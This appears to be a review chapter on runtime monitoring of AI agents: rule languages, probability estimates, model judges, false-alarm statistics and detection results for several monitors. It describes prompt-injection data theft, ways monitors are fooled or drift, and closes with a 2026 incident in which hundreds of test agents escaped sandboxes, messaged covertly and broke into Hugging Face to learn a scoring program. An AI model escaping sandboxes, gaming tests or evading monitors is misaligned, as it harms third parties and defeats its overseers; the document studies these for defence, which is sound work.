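The simplest way for a monitor to judge an action is to apply a rule that someone has written. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this. A rule consists of an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. Their example is for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
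enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the model proposes a transfer and the software checks the recipient before carrying it out. The transfer goes through if the recipient is the user's son Bob, but the user has to approve it first if the agent has picked a new colleague who is also called Bob.

For the email assistant, the trigger would be a call to the sending tool, and the condition would be a recipient outside the address book. This rule would catch the email to the stranger. Rules can also run after a tool returns a result or when the agent finishes its task. Instead of asking the user, they can stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or prompt the model to reconsider.

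Writing the condition is the difficult part, because somebody has to program `is_to_family_member` and supply a correct list of relatives. In a test with a simulated household robot, one rule allowed the robot to pour water only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This keeps water off a laptop, but it also blocks any harmless target missing from the list. For agents that write code, one rule flagged programs that rebuild objects from stored data, which can be dangerous. The researchers inspected the 24 flagged programs and judged all of them harmless. They also had a language model write rules, which saves work, but the generated rules missed some of the risky code.

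AgentSpec's conditions can refer to the agent's earlier steps, and AARM requires the monitor to keep a record of them. After step $n$, the monitor adds the action $a_n$, its output $o_n$ and some derived signals $\delta_n$, such as how confidential the data was, to the session's context:

$$C_n = C_{n-1} \cup \{a_n, o_n, \delta_n\}$$

One of Errico's sample rules uses this record to block an email to an outside address if the agent has already read personal data in the same session. In his example, the user wants a summary of the quarter's sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email an outside partner. Each call is allowed on its own and only the combination is suspicious, so a monitor that judged each call separately would let both through.

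This rule would not suit the email assistant. Almost every inbox contains personal data, so the assistant could not reply to any outsider after reading the mail. A more precise rule would need to identify which data ends up in the reply. Pattern matching can find an account number, but the model may paraphrase what it has read, and Errico concedes that this makes data hard to track.

He also proposes responses for less clear cases. Some actions, such as deleting the company's main database, stay forbidden whatever reason the agent gives. Others, such as deleting records, are normally forbidden but can go ahead if they fit the user's request, for example to clean up test data. If the monitor lacks the information to decide, it can hold the action until someone provides it.

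### Departures from normal behaviour

In anomaly detection, engineers record what an agent usually does, and the monitor flags large departures from that pattern, so nobody has to describe an attack in advance. If the email assistant normally opens a dozen messages per request and suddenly opens two thousand, something is probably wrong, even if each call is permitted.

The planted request for the security code would be harder to catch with anomaly detection, because carrying it out takes an ordinary amount of activity, one search and one email. The recipient is new, but people often write to new addresses. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to catching bulk theft than the theft of one valuable item. An attacker may also be able to change what the monitor treats as normal if the monitor learns from records the attacker can influence. Zambare and colleagues changed their agent's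 behaviour in a similar way, by adding false entries to its history.

Errico would also measure how far each action has moved from the user's original request. Software can do this by converting the request and the action into lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar. In his example, a user wants help preparing for a meeting about the Johnson account. The agent looks up the account, reads the client's emails, notices a remark about a competitor's prices, searches for more about the competitor and ends up in confidential strategy documents. No attacker is involved, and each step follows plausibly from the one before, so comparing each step only with the previous one would miss the problem. Comparing it with the original request might reveal it. Companies would have to decide for themselves how much distance to allow, and a low threshold would also flag useful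 detours.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

Most rules take effect only when the agent is about to break them. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) tries to warn earlier by estimating the probability that a run will stay safe. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

They first reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. They then count how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In their example, 31 of 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%. If $q(s)$ is the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from state $s$, then

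$$q(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,q(s'),$$

where $P(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. Unsafe states have $q=0$, and states from which the robot can no longer reach an unsafe state have $q=1$.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off and finishes with probability 0.7, and walks out with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and stays away too long with probability 0.2. Then

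$$q_{\text{in}} = 0.7 + 0.3\,q_{\text{out}}, \qquad q_{\text{out}} = 0.8\,q_{\text{in}},$$

which gives $q_{\text{in}} \approx 0.92$ and $q_{\text{out}} \approx 0.74$. If the monitor intervenes below 0.9, it does nothing while the robot cooks but responds as soon as the robot leaves, before it has broken the rule.

In Wang and Wei's own demonstration, the robot plans to leave the kitchen and the estimate is 0.86, again with a threshold of 0.9. The software adds a warning to the model's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The warning is only advice, so the model still chooses the next action, which might be to turn off the stove before leaving.

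The monitor can halt the robot instead of issuing a warning. With GPT-4o-mini in control and no monitor, 40.63% of household runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.38% of tasks. Halting the robot when the monitor's score fell below 0.9 cut the unsafe share to 2.60%, but the robot then completed only 10.42% of tasks. With warnings at the same threshold, it completed 47.74% of tasks, but 14.07% of runs were still unsafe. In driving simulations, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the false alarm rate on safe runs from zero to 100%.

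The estimates are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs per task, but they calculate that the household setting would need at least 530 for their strongest guarantee, that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. Even then, if the estimate were 0.86, the true probability could still be 0.95, which is above the threshold. The method also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the estimate can be wrong if the list of yes-or-no questions leaves out an important fact.

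These tests had no attacker, and the driving software was not a language model. An attacker could make the probabilities wrong, because they come from runs recorded before deployment. If the email assistant almost never mailed a security code in those runs, the estimated probability of that step would be very low, but a planted message could make it likely. A warning in the prompt might not stop the assistant, which could follow the attacker's text instead.

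### A second model as judge

Engineers can use a language model to judge questions that are too open-ended for a written rule or a table of probabilities, such as whether a reply discloses something the user would want to keep private. The model receives the user's request and the proposed call, perhaps with some of the session's history, and decides whether the call fits the request. It can detect a paraphrased secret that no pattern would match.

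AgentSpec includes a lightweight option that tells the agent's own model it has triggered a rule and prompts it to plan a correction. This may work for an ordinary mistake. But if planted text has already influenced the model, that text is probably still in its input and could affect the correction too.

A separate judge has the same weakness if it reads the same mail. Engineers can show it only the user's request and the proposed call, which keeps out most of the hostile text. But the judge may then lack the information to assess whether a reply is appropriate, because that depends on what the sender wrote. More context would help it assess the action but would also give the attacker more opportunity to influence its verdict. A judge also adds a model call to each check, whereas ProbGuard can look up a stored household estimate in under 50 milliseconds.

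### Blocking and alerting

Rules that software checks before each tool call, such as CaMeL's policies, can count as both prevention and monitoring, so a more useful distinction is whether a monitor blocks an action before it does harm or raises an alert afterwards. To block an action, the monitor must make the agent wait for its decision. Errico requires this and rejects designs in which the tool may start work while the check is still running. He also requires calls to fail if the monitor is unavailable, which is safer but means that every monitor outage also stops the agent. Alerting avoids these delays, and a false alarm takes an investigator's time without interrupting the user's task. Slow or error-prone detectors can therefore reasonably be used for alerts, provided that someone can still limit the damage when the alert arrives.

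*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The email assistant's monitor can stop an outgoing message, but it can't stop new mail from arriving or a recipient from forwarding a message the assistant has already sent.

### Requirements for a trustworthy monitor

The standard requirements for a blocking monitor date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the recommendations of an expert panel, which assumed that some users would write hostile programs to take control of the machine. Security engineers took from this work the idea of a reference monitor, software that decides whether to allow each attempt to reach protected data. The monitor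 must check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

An agent's monitor can fail any of these requirements. If a developer adds a new tool and forgets to connect it to the monitor, the monitor is no longer always invoked. If the agent can edit the file containing its own rules, as Amp could, the monitor does not resist tampering. A short program that compares recipients with an approved list may be small enough to verify, but a language model acting as judge is not, because nobody can check how it will respond to every possible text. The judge may still catch attacks that the short program misses.

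The panel wanted verification because it distrusted testing. At the time, "tiger teams" of experts tested computers by trying to break into them, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson points out that fixing the flaws a team finds does not show that it found them all, and that if a team finds none, the system's security is unknown. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that has survived a round of simulated attacks.

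He also saw little chance of securing a system by adding controls after its design was complete. Putting a monitor around an existing language model can still work, because the model doesn't have to be secure if it can reach data and tools only through the monitor. But engineers have to design the rest of the system so that the model has no other route to them, which is hard once an agent has a code shell and a dozen connected services.

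### Rules that watching and halting can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all three requirements can't enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it if the next one would break a rule. They have no information about what the program might do later or would have done in other circumstances. He proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

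1. Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Any run that breaks the rule does so within a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of runs that obey the rule, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be the first $i$ steps of run $\sigma$. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if every run that breaks the rule has a point after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable:

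$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Schneider's example is a rule that a program must not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor needs to track only whether the program has read a file yet. It allows everything until then, and afterwards halts the program at the first attempt to send. This works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hidden deep in the system.

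Several monitors of this kind can run together and enforce all their rules at once, so a company can add rules one at a time without weakening the existing ones, though each new rule may block some legitimate work. Schneider also finds that letting the program replace a forbidden step with a permitted one, instead of halting it, does not increase the range of rules a monitor can enforce. ProbGuard falls outside his definition because it uses information about likely future steps, but its estimates do not guarantee that a run will be safe.

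A rule that the assistant must eventually answer every urgent message is not a safety property, because the assistant could always answer later, so no finite run shows a violation. If the rule has a deadline, a finite run can show a violation. Wang and Wei add deadlines to traffic laws, such as a requirement to start moving within ten seconds when the light is green and the road is clear. But time keeps passing after a program is halted, so a monitor that can only halt the assistant can't enforce a one-hour deadline. It can enforce a deadline of 20 steps by halting the assistant before the twentieth, which satisfies the rule even though nobody gets a reply.

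### Why secrecy is different

Rules about information flow fail the first condition, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. Suppose an outsider asks to meet the user on Thursday. One assistant checks the private calendar and declines only if the user has an appointment. Another checks the calendar but declines every invitation from outsiders. If the user has an appointment on Thursday, both assistants take the same steps and send the same reply. Only the first assistant's reply reveals anything about the calendar, but a monitor that sees only this run cannot distinguish the two.

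Halting the agent can itself create a leak. Suppose a monitor stops the second assistant from replying whenever the calendar shows a medical appointment. An outsider who knows this can learn about the appointment from the missing reply, although the assistant's usual refusal would have revealed nothing. Blocked requests can leak information in the same way in designs that separate the planning model from untrusted data. Safety properties don't have this problem, because ruling out more runs never violates them.

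A monitor can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule than secrecy requires. For example, it could forbid all replies to outsiders once the assistant has opened the calendar. That would stop the leak from the first assistant, but it would also block the second one's harmless replies. Alternatively, the monitor could enforce a weaker guarantee, such as the explicit secrecy that FIDES enforces.

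### Filters with less computing power than the model

Schneider's monitors must also recognise a forbidden step when it occurs, which is harder if the harm lies in the meaning of a text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a filter can make that judgment with less computing power than the model it protects. Companies usually want a cheaper filter, since one as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would itself need to be made safe.

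Ball and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models that no prompt filter can fully protect if it runs much faster than the model. Such a filter can't distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones, roughly because recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues construct these models specially for the proof and acknowledge that the models' behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no general method can produce a fast, reliable prompt filter for every possible model, but it doesn't show how often filters fail on the models people use. A separate theorem covers filters that check a model's outputs. It applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but its proof also relies on a specially constructed model and standard of harm.

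They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That conclusion is too broad if it covers every external control on an agent, because the theorems concern filters that have to classify text as harmful or harmless. A rule against writing to unapproved addresses doesn't require that judgment. The theorems are more relevant when the assistant may write to an outsider but must not disclose the security code. The monitor then has to judge the message itself, and a filter that uses little compute may not recognise the code if the agent has rewritten it in another form.

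## How many attacks do monitors catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

The best monitors catch between two-thirds and nearly all attacks in tests run by their own makers. Their false alarm rates matter at least as much, because almost everything an agent does is harmless. These rates are also much harder to establish.

### Three monitors and their results

Uber runs a monitor called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) on its employees' laptops (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *ADR*). Meta's LlamaFirewall is a free set of detectors for agents (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). AgentSentinel watches the operating system to monitor agents that control a whole computer (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *AgentSentinel*). The table gives their main results, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

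| Monitor | Test set, and who ran the test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Average delay | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | ADR-Bench, its makers | 28 of 42 (67%) | 0 of 260 harmless tasks | 18.5 s | $0.024 |
| ADR | AgentDojo, its makers | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 harmless tasks (5.5%) | 18.5 s | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo, its makers | about 90% of those that had succeeded | about 11% of completed harmless tasks | – | – |
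| LlamaFirewall | ADR-Bench, ADR's makers | 8 of 42 (19%) | 40 of 260 harmless tasks (15%) | 93.8 s | $0.459 |
| AgentSentinel | BadComputerUse, its makers | 79.6% of scenarios | – | – | – |

ADR works from the logs that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code leave on a laptop. Once an hour, a program collects the logs and reconstructs each session, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning and every tool call. A language model (GPT-4o in the tests) screens the sessions and dismisses those that look clearly harmless. The others go to Claude Sonnet 4, which can read the source code of the tools involved, look up known attack techniques and check company policy before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

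The 42 attacks in ADR-Bench cover 17 techniques. ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 79%, even for the same mix of attack types. Li and colleagues also used an automated attacker to find weaknesses in ADR before deployment, and added what it found to the list of known attacks. But they do not report how often an attacker who adapts to the finished system gets past it.

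Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a fast text scanner with a slower check on the agent's behaviour. The scanner, Prompt Guard 2, looks for phrasing typical of attacks and takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens. The previous version looked more generally for attempts to change the agent's goal, but it had no information about what the user wanted and raised too many false alarms, so Meta limited the new version to typical attack phrasing. The behavioural check, AlignmentCheck, uses a larger model to assess from the record of the session whether the agent is still pursuing the user's request. On Meta's own benchmark, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 4%.

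On AgentDojo, the two detectors together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% of attacked scenarios to 1.75%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, so the detectors wrongly flagged roughly one in ten of the harmless runs that had gone well. Chennabasappa and colleagues calculated these figures from recorded runs with one fixed attack, so no attacker could respond to the defence. They counted a flag at any point in a run as a successful defence, which assumes the flag would have come in time to stop the attack.

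The much worse result on ADR-Bench is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as a different Meta model, Llama Guard 3, with some simple rules. Meta describes it differently, so they may have tested another configuration. Their benchmark also includes breaches of company policy, which a scanner for typical attack phrasing is unlikely to catch. In their AgentDojo test, LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks but flagged 21 of 55 harmless tasks.

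AgentSentinel suspends each sensitive operation, such as opening a protected file or starting a program, until written rules or a language model have judged it against the user's task. Its success rate against attacks averages 79.6%, but ranges from 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues also report a "false positive rate" of 10.8%. This is a share of the 60 attack scenarios, since it adds up to 100% with their other four outcomes, so it does not show how often AgentSentinel would interrupt ordinary work. In one case, the agent needed a program for reading PDFs. The monitor blocked it from installing the program and then from building it from source code, and the agent gave up.

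Hu and colleagues could not time the checks accurately because network delays varied too much, but they did count them. Across 525 tool calls, a language model had to judge 1,495 operations, nearly three per call. Written rules handled another 2,811, and AgentSentinel reused earlier verdicts for 684.

Of these results, only AgentSentinel's include attacks designed to target the monitor itself. Hu and colleagues aimed five attacks at different parts of the monitor and ran each with four models. The monitor blocked the attack in 17 of the 20 runs. This is encouraging, but the monitor's own designers wrote the attacks, and the test was much easier than the searches that used hundreds of tries to defeat most input detectors.

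### What a false alarm rate counts

The more tool results a detector scans in a session, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm, just as an attacker is more likely to succeed with more attempts. Tasks in ADR-Bench involve 28.5 tool calls on average. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of results would flag about 2.8% of harmless sessions of that length, if its errors are independent. For a company with 10,000 such sessions a day, that is about 280 false alarms a day.

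*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured detectors' catch rates and false alarm rates on AgentDojo. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each flagged about 30% of harmless tool results, which would have stopped 69% and 60% of tasks, respectively. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of harmless results, enough to stop 3.1% of tasks. One Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6% and the other flagged none. But a low false alarm rate doesn't show that a detector catches attacks, because a detector that never flags anything has no false alarms. Prompt Guard stopped few attacks in Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests.

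Studies also differ in how they treat undecided cases. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts each harmless run its monitor blocks as an error, but in one experiment it excludes runs that the monitor's first two layers left undecided. It reports the share of undecided runs separately. Readers need both figures because a monitor can look accurate by deciding only the easy cases.

Some false alarms occur because harmless work and an attack begin the same way. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's Slack setting, where the user's task and the attacker's both require the agent to read every channel. Monitors that looked ahead at how a run might continue flagged this reading. They also flagged runs in which the agent forwarded an article containing planted text. These flags count as false alarms because the agent did not obey the text, but a company might well want to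 know about the forwarding, since it could expose another agent to the attack.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research in which monitors that checked recorded runs against formal rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

### When nearly every session is harmless

Suppose that a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of which contains an attack, and that its monitor catches 67% of attacks. If $r$ is the share of sessions that contain an attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

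$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}.$$

With $r = 1/10{,}000$ and $d = 0.67$, this gives:

| False alarm rate per session | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 40% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 87% |

Even if a monitor raises false alarms in only 0.1% of harmless sessions, about 94% of its alarms are false. Catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only from 6% to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0067%, or one in 15,000 harmless sessions.

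People often overlook how rare an event is when they judge the evidence for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught everything and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 70% of intrusions instead, that share would fall only to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

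Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the person who has to respond. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm long before half its warnings were false. People who no longer trust an alarm may ignore its real warnings too.

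This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on recorded runs, 8.1% of which contain misbehaviour by the agent, and calls that a realistic base rate. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, catches 95.4% of the bad runs and flags 5.6% of the good ones, so about 60% of its alarms are real. If only one of 10,000 daily runs were bad, the same monitor would raise about 560 false alarms a day, and fewer than 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

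ADR's zero false alarms among 260 harmless tasks look like an answer to this, but 260 tasks are too few. If the true false alarm rate is $f$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-f)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 260$ this is about 1.15%. So ADR's result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with 115 false alarms per 10,000 daily sessions, and then only about 0.6% of alarms would be real. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. Uber's agents produce that many sessions in three days, but someone would have to confirm that they were harmless. The bound also assumes that the tested sessions resemble those in daily use. In the AgentDojo test, ADR's false alarm rate was 5.5%.

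A monitor can be useful even when attacks are rare. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alarm, ten false alarms a day take less than two hours to check, which may be worthwhile to catch two attacks every three days. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the checks would take about 17 hours a day. Even ten false alarms a day would be too many if each one stopped an employee's work.

A second check also reviews a group of sessions in which attacks are more common. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the first monitor flags about 11 of every 10,000 sessions. About 6% of those flagged are attacks, compared with 0.01% of all sessions. If a slower check then confirmed 90% of the attacks and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 55% of the remaining alarms would be real, but overall detection would drop to 60%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and a long, unusual session may cause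 errors in both.

ADR's two stages have a similar drawback. The screening model is supposed to pass on anything doubtful, but it evidently closes some sessions that contain attacks. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the slower model, the detection rate rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, with two false alarms. The cost rose from $0.024 to $0.031 per task, or by about $70 a day for 10,000 sessions. The false alarms matter more than the money. If the same rates held for 10,000 sessions and one attack a day, removing the screening would each week catch about one more attack and raise more than 500 extra false alarms. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but Uber's choice of the setting with fewer alarms is understandable.

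### Results from deployment

Li and colleagues report that ADR ran at Uber for more than ten months, covering over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, most of it by Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alarms came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large body of code.

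A third of ADR's alerts were real, far more than the 6% in the worked example, but ADR was mostly finding problems that are more common than attacks. The most frequent was passwords and access keys leaving the company's network, usually by accident. Li and colleagues do not give the total number of alerts, so readers cannot calculate the false alarm rate per session from these percentages. They also do not show how many attacks ADR missed, because analysts looked only at the sessions it flagged.

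The average delay of 18.5 seconds also excludes the wait for the logs, which can take up to an hour. Credentials had often already left the company by the time an alert arrived, and there were soon more of these alerts than people could review. ADR also detected two staged attacks, one in an internal security exercise and one modelled on a published attack that used a hidden instruction in a work ticket. These tests confirm that the system works in realistic conditions, but they used known techniques.

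Deployments in which the monitor raises no alarms provide even less evidence. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a monitor in a working agent system that checks for silent failures, which are faults that produce plausible output and no error message. The monitor ran once a day for 12 days, with the measures fixed in advance. It raised no alarms, so under the study's own rules the paper reports no figure for the share of alarms that were correct. If each daily run counts as one trial, a false alarm rate of up to 22% per run would still be compatible with that result. The trial did show that the monitor could be switched on without disrupting the system.

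### When normal behaviour changes

Anomaly detection is also difficult because an agent's normal behaviour keeps changing. Suppose the email assistant usually opens about a dozen messages per request, and its monitor flags any request that opens more than 50. The company then adds a tool for searching old mail, and ordinary requests start to open 80. The monitor will flag harmless work until someone updates its baseline, the record of normal behaviour it uses for comparison. New notes in the assistant's memory or a new model can have the same effect.

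A monitor that updates its own baseline avoids these alarms but may come to treat an attack as normal. In 2000, Axelsson listed this as a known weakness of anomaly detection. If a monitor flags outgoing mail only when the volume doubles from one day to the next, an increase of 5% a day never triggers it, although the volume more than quadruples within a month. An attack already under way when engineers record the baseline is recorded as normal behaviour from the start. Keeping an old, checked baseline alongside the updated one would reveal slow changes, but someone would still have to decide which were legitimate.

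*Passing the Test You Trained On* offers some indirect evidence of how much a new tool can change a detector's false-alarm rate. Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. On harmless tool results, it flagged 30.1% in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, another benchmark, whose results are structured data. A typical false alarm was a message confirming a password change. Testing this detector only on email would not have shown how often it would flag harmless results from other tools. Changing the model can also affect the number of false alarms. In AgentSentinel's tests, the same model ran the agent and judged its actions. The share of attack scenarios with a wrongly blocked operation ranged from zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 23.3% with GPT-4-Turbo.

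These comparisons are between different conditions, and do not follow one agent as it changes over months. Li and colleagues list model changes as a risk to ADR but do not measure their effect. Uber keeps the versions of its models and prompts fixed, and reruns ADR-Bench and AgentDojo before any update. These reruns should catch a serious loss of accuracy, but not a small one that still matters in daily use. Suppose an update raised the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean ten false alarms instead of one, but ADR-Bench's 260 harmless tasks would still produce no false alarms 77% of the time.

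### Whether detectors share the model's weaknesses

One objection to monitoring is that many monitors are themselves language models, so text that fools the agent may also fool the monitor. Suppose 2% of planted messages fool an agent and its monitor misses a third of attacks. If the two fail independently, about 0.7% of the messages get past both. But if the monitor misses every message that fools the agent, the full 2% get through.

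AgentSentinel's three failures against adaptive attacks support the objection. In all three, the attacker's text misled a language model inside the monitor, either the one that judged operations or the one that summarised the user's task for it. Hu and colleagues suggest using different models for these two jobs, which might help if the models have different weaknesses. No choice of model would help detect a forged approval that reads exactly like a real one, and detectors performed close to chance on such approvals.

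The objection is weaker when the monitor has evidence that the attacker did not write. AgentSentinel's average success rate fell from 79.6% to 29.2% when Hu and colleagues limited it to the agent's tool calls, without records of what those calls did inside the operating system. In one scenario, the agent used an unfamiliar tool to view a file. The command looked harmless, but the tool was a script that ran whatever it was given, which the monitor could detect only from the operating system's records. ADR's detection rate fell less, from 66.7% to 57.1%, when it could not read the source code of the agent's tools.

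In their survey of attacks and defences, *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) consider runtime monitoring especially valuable against attackers who adapt to get past fixed prompt defences. This is plausible for monitors that check an action's effects, since rewording a message does not change which file a program opens, but less so for monitors that only scan the message.

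A detector that a determined attacker can fool still stops people who reuse published attacks, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. The benefit depends on who is attacking, which none of these tests measures. The 67% and 90% in the table are shares of attacks chosen for testing. A company may do better than these figures if its attackers mostly copy old techniques, or much worse if it faces a single skilled attacker.

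Monitoring also leaves a record, which can be useful even when the detector misses an attack. With the Claude models, AgentSentinel missed some attacks because a setting kept the relevant events from reaching the model that judges them, but the events were still in the log. A full record of prompts and tool results is itself worth stealing, so it needs protection. Uber keeps ADR's records for 13 months, removes passwords and keys from them where it can, and lets only security staff read them.

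After ADR revealed how often credentials were leaking at Uber, engineers added a preventive check that runs before a prompt reaches the coding agent. It uses no language model and looks for strings that have the format or randomness of a password or key. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials and six were not. Unless those six kept recurring, its false alarm rate was below the 0.0067% needed in the worked example. It achieves this by looking for one easily recognised thing. Li and colleagues say that such simple checks fail against attacks that can be detected only by understanding what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

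## How quickly have real incidents been noticed and stopped?

The best-documented incidents of 2026 took days or months to notice. In July, OpenAI's agents had access to parts of Hugging Face's systems for more than two days, and OpenAI did not realise this until a week after the attack had ended. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, and nobody noticed until August.

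In both cases, the agents overstepped their authority while trying to complete a task, without an attacker steering them. In other incidents, an outsider steers the agent, usually by prompt injection. The two kinds of incident call for partly different preventive controls, but responding to them involves much the same work.

### Attacks that researchers found first

EchoLeak, the attack in which a crafted email led an agent to send out private data, worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. It got past Copilot's filter for planted instructions and its restrictions on links. Security researchers discovered the attack and told Microsoft, which fixed the service before they published the attack. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

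Another case from 2025 shows how a sound control can become outdated. Salesforce allowed its agents' output to contact only web domains on an approved list. One of those domains had expired, and researchers bought it. An agent that followed planted instructions could then send customer data to the researchers without breaking the rule. Salesforce took the domain back and tightened its checks. A company can guard against this by regularly checking who owns each domain on its list.

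The only people known to have carried out these two attacks were testing them, so the cases show how vendors handle a reported weakness but not how long a company would take to notice a real theft.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. They escaped their sandboxes through the shared package service mentioned earlier. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and many agents given those 198 tasks looked for ways to cheat.

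In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work they did at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

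There had been warnings for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left the first message for other agents on 12 May. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to pass messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

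Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. This time the responders discovered that agents had obtained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and built a replacement that blocked the flaws they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the messages between agents mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet again. OpenAI says the agents had found another, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

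Agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Early on Saturday 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal credentials for the company's own systems. Over the next two days, agents ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator access to internal clusters of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly detection system that uses a language model to sort security signals, and says that combining these signals revealed the breach. The company later published a more detailed timeline. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had picked up the attack, but their alerts did not get a high enough priority, and nobody connected them while it was going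 on. The security team cut off network access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the server first revealed its credentials.

The attack was already slowing by then. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. It is therefore hard to say how much more damage the agents would have done if Hugging Face had not intervened.

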